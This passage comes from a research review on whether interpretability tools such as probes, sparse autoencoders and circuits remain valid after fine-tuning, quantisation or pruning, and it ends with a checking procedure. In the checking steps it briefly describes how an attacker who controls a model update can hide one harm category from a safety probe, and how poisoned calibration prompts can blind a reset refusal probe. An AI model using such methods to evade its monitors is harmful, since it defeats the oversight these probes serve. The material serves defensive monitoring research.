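This apparently strong forecast mostly identifies questions whose margin moves easily under any training. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, which normally causes much less misalignment. The values of R for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 across questions. Ordinary chat data pushed the margin more strongly towards misalignment than insecure code did. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the teaching version.

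Nadaf's forecast can therefore rank questions but not training datasets, while update size can rank updates but not the findings that each one affects. A forecast for probes might account for both the update and the probe by multiplying the actual update by the gradient of the probe's average score, instead of using the gradient of M. This would estimate how far the score will shift, but none of the studies here has tried it.

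### Measuring how far a matrix's main directions turn

Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, combine three weight-based measures to judge whether fine-tuning reuses a model's earlier structure or replaces it. They apply them to models that process satellite data and photographs, not language models. The first two are the relative update size and the effective rank of ΔW divided by the largest possible rank. The third, the Spectral Stability Index (SSI), measures how much the strongest directions of a weight matrix overlap before and after fine-tuning:

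SSI = (‖UᵀU′‖² + ‖VᵀV′‖²) / 2k.

The columns of U and V are the k strongest output and input directions of the earlier matrix, and the columns of U′ and V′ are those of the fine-tuned matrix. The index is 1 if the earlier and fine-tuned directions span the same spaces and 0 if the spaces are at right angles. In the 2×2 example from the first section, the strongest direction turned by about 6 degrees, so with k = 1 the index is cos²(6°), or 0.99. Turkoglu and colleagues use k = 32.

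The differences between models were large. Fine-tuning DINOv3, a recent model for photographs, to label objects in images changed the weights by about 2 percent, and the index was at least 0.998. Fine-tuning CROMA, a model for satellite images, to map crops changed the weights by more than 90 percent, and the index was 0.24 in attention layers and 0.28 in MLPs.

The measures can also disagree. When DINOv3 was fine-tuned for crop mapping, the index was 0.91, which suggests that most of the earlier structure survived. But the update's effective rank was 76 percent of the maximum, so judging by rank alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

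Turkoglu and colleagues compared the index with CKA in five satellite models fine-tuned on the same task and found a correlation of 0.92. With five models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to more than 0.99. They didn't test the index against a probe, SAE or circuit. Since probes can fail while CKA stays high, agreement with CKA is only weak evidence that the index could predict which findings to redo.

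A high index may not even mean that the model still works. Turkoglu and colleagues found that random updates disturb the strongest directions much less than real updates of the same size. But in Altaf's test on a language model, random updates ruined the model's answers while the real update improved them. A researcher who based a forecast on this index could therefore mistake the harmful update for the safer one. To confirm this, someone would need to measure both the index and the quality of the answers on the same model.

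### Large changes that leave tools working

Compression can change a model's weights a lot without teaching it anything new, so it can be used to test whether the size of a change alone determines if a tool becomes stale. If it did, a large change would always do more damage than a small one.

Quantisation to 4 bits is one example. Duan doesn't report how much it changed the weights, but a rough calculation is possible. If the weights are normally distributed and rounded in blocks of 64, the largest weight in a block is usually about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. Four bits allow 16 values, which are 0.33 standard deviations apart if they are evenly spaced between −2.5 and 2.5. The typical rounding error is that gap divided by √12, or about 0.10 standard deviations, so the relative update size is about 10 percent.

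By this estimate, 4-bit quantisation changes the weights more than instruction tuning did in six of the seven released pairs that Altaf measured. But quantisation barely affected Duan's probes, while LoRA damaged many of them. Duan's LoRA adapters probably changed the weights by less than 10 percent, in which case the smaller updates did more damage. This conclusion is tentative because no one has measured both changes.

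Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, gives a clearer comparison. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) pruned Gemma 3 1B in two ways and applied an SAE from the original model to the pruned versions. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, which makes the smallest possible total change for a given number of deleted weights. Wanda also considers how strong each weight's inputs are, so it may remove larger weights that have little effect.

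With half the weights removed, the SAE left 7.7 percent of the variance unexplained after magnitude pruning and 2.4 percent after Wanda, compared with 1.1 percent in the original model. Magnitude pruning therefore caused more reconstruction error, even though it changed the weights less. Both changes were large by the standards of fine-tuning, since deleting the smallest half of weights that follow a bell curve changes them by about 27 percent of their norm.

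These results also show why low reconstruction error isn't enough. After Wanda removed half the weights, the model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, which means it could no longer predict text. The SAE still explained 97.6 percent of the variance. Borobia and colleagues conclude that researchers can keep using the old SAE at this level of pruning, but in this case they would be using it to interpret a model that no longer works.

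The evidence is better for other models. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the attention and MLP weights from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. SAEs trained on the original models performed nearly as well on the pruned models as SAEs trained on the pruned models themselves, in tests that included reconstruction and the models' predictions.

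Borobia and colleagues also tried to forecast which individual latents would survive pruning. They trained SAEs on the original and pruned models and counted a latent as surviving if the pruned model's SAE had a closely matching direction. Rare latents survived more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76 percent of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15 percent of the most common fifth. A forecast based on how often a latent was active and how many weights were removed had an AUC of about 0.80.

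Researchers need forecasts like this one, which distinguish between individual latents. But part of the pattern may come from how the SAEs were trained. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared less than 4 percent of their latents, while SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models shared more than half. This suggests that the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same random weights. Rare latents receive fewer training updates, so they may match because they stayed close to that shared starting point. Latents that survived also had no more effect on the model's output than those that didn't.

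### The experiment that is missing

Researchers would need to vary size and rank separately to find out whether either predicts which earlier findings no longer hold. They could do this with little compute by using existing fine-tuned models. Multiplying the weight update ΔW by 0.25, 0.5 or 2 changes its size without changing its rank or directions. Keeping only the directions with the largest singular values, then rescaling to the original norm, lowers the rank without changing the size. Testing random updates with the same singular values as ΔW would show how much the effect on earlier findings depends on the update's directions.

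The study would need several model families and dozens of updates trained separately on different kinds of data. Duan's eight trained adapters would be too few, because all the cells from one adapter share the same update. For each update, the researchers would test existing SAEs, small circuits, and probes for different properties at several layers. They would record changes in AUC and in the share of prompts flagged, the effect of SAEs on the model's predictions, and the faithfulness of circuits.

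The researchers could then compare forecasts from update size, rank, activation drift and drift along each probe's direction. The baseline should be a lookup table indexed by the kind of update and the kind of tool. When holding out data, the researchers should keep merged and unmerged versions of an adapter together, and they should hold out a whole model family in at least one test. If update size forecast better than the lookup table in that test, that would be a good reason to use it when deciding what to recheck.

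### A checking procedure

There is little public evidence on whether AI developers recheck their interpretability tools for each new model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did test the latents of their reused GPT-4o SAE by steering. Shire and Kim study a situation in which a developer replaces the model but keeps the old probe and cut-off, and they describe this as an assumption rather than a documented practice.

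The evidence so far supports checking in this order, from the cheapest test to the most expensive:

1. Confirm that the fine-tuned model comes from the checkpoint on which the finding was made. The cosine between their weights is usually enough, but rank isn't, as Altaf's comparison of two unrelated OLMo models showed. It also helps to compare the configuration files and prompt formats. In seven of the 18 pairs of checkpoints that Shire and Kim studied, settings such as the context length, position encoding or vocabulary had changed.

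2. Measure the size of the update in each layer. A very large update is a reason to expect trouble, as with Gemma v1 2B's base SAE. A small one is not a reason to skip the remaining steps, since small updates can still redirect a behaviour or shift a probe's scores. The rank can help describe the update, but there is no evidence that a low rank makes a finding safer.

3. Measure activation drift on inputs that matter to the finding. For a refusal probe, these should include harmful and harmless requests in the chat format, with separate results for the tokens that the probe reads. Drift along the probe's direction is more informative than total drift or CKA. For an SAE, it's worth checking which latents have become active in new contexts.

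4. Test the tool directly on the fine-tuned model, even if the drift is small. The details depend on the tool:

   - A probe needs a check of both its AUC and its cut-off. With no new labels, a developer can score stored harmless prompts and estimate the share flagged from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If the cut-off is 2.33 and the scores change from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to 0.3 and 1.1, the estimated share rises from 1 to 3.3 percent. In Shire and Kim's tests, this method caught 92 percent of cases where the share had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90 percent of the others. A rule based on AUC caught 2 percent.
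   - An SAE needs a comparison of the model's predictions with and without its reconstruction, and a fresh look at the labels of the latents that matter.
   - A circuit needs a faithfulness test in the new model, alongside random circuits of the same size.

If there are too many probes to test at once, Duan's predictor can help decide which to test first. Safety probes also need labelled harmful prompts for each category they cover. Shire and Kim showed that an attacker who controls the update can hide one category from a probe without triggering either the AUC rule or the check on harmless prompts. The attack worked on one of three categories, in three of five attempts, and held-out harmful prompts exposed it each time.

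5. Try a cheap repair, then repeat the direct test. Resetting the cut-off fixes a shift in a probe's scores, and mapping the new activations back to the old ones can restore its ranking. A short period of further training can restore an SAE's reconstruction. The data for these repairs must be trustworthy. When Shire and Kim slipped ten carefully chosen harmful prompts into a set of 1,000 supposedly harmless ones, the reset probe caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

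6. Redo the work if the repair fails, or if fine-tuning targeted the behaviour that the finding explains. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a circuit for a newly trained task needs a fresh search. For a probe, redoing the work also helps to show what went wrong. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the frozen probe lost 0.150 during reinforcement learning, but a probe retrained at each checkpoint still lost 0.072. Retraining recovered about half of the loss. The rest suggests that the property itself had become harder to read from the activations, so the earlier finding needed revising along with the probe.
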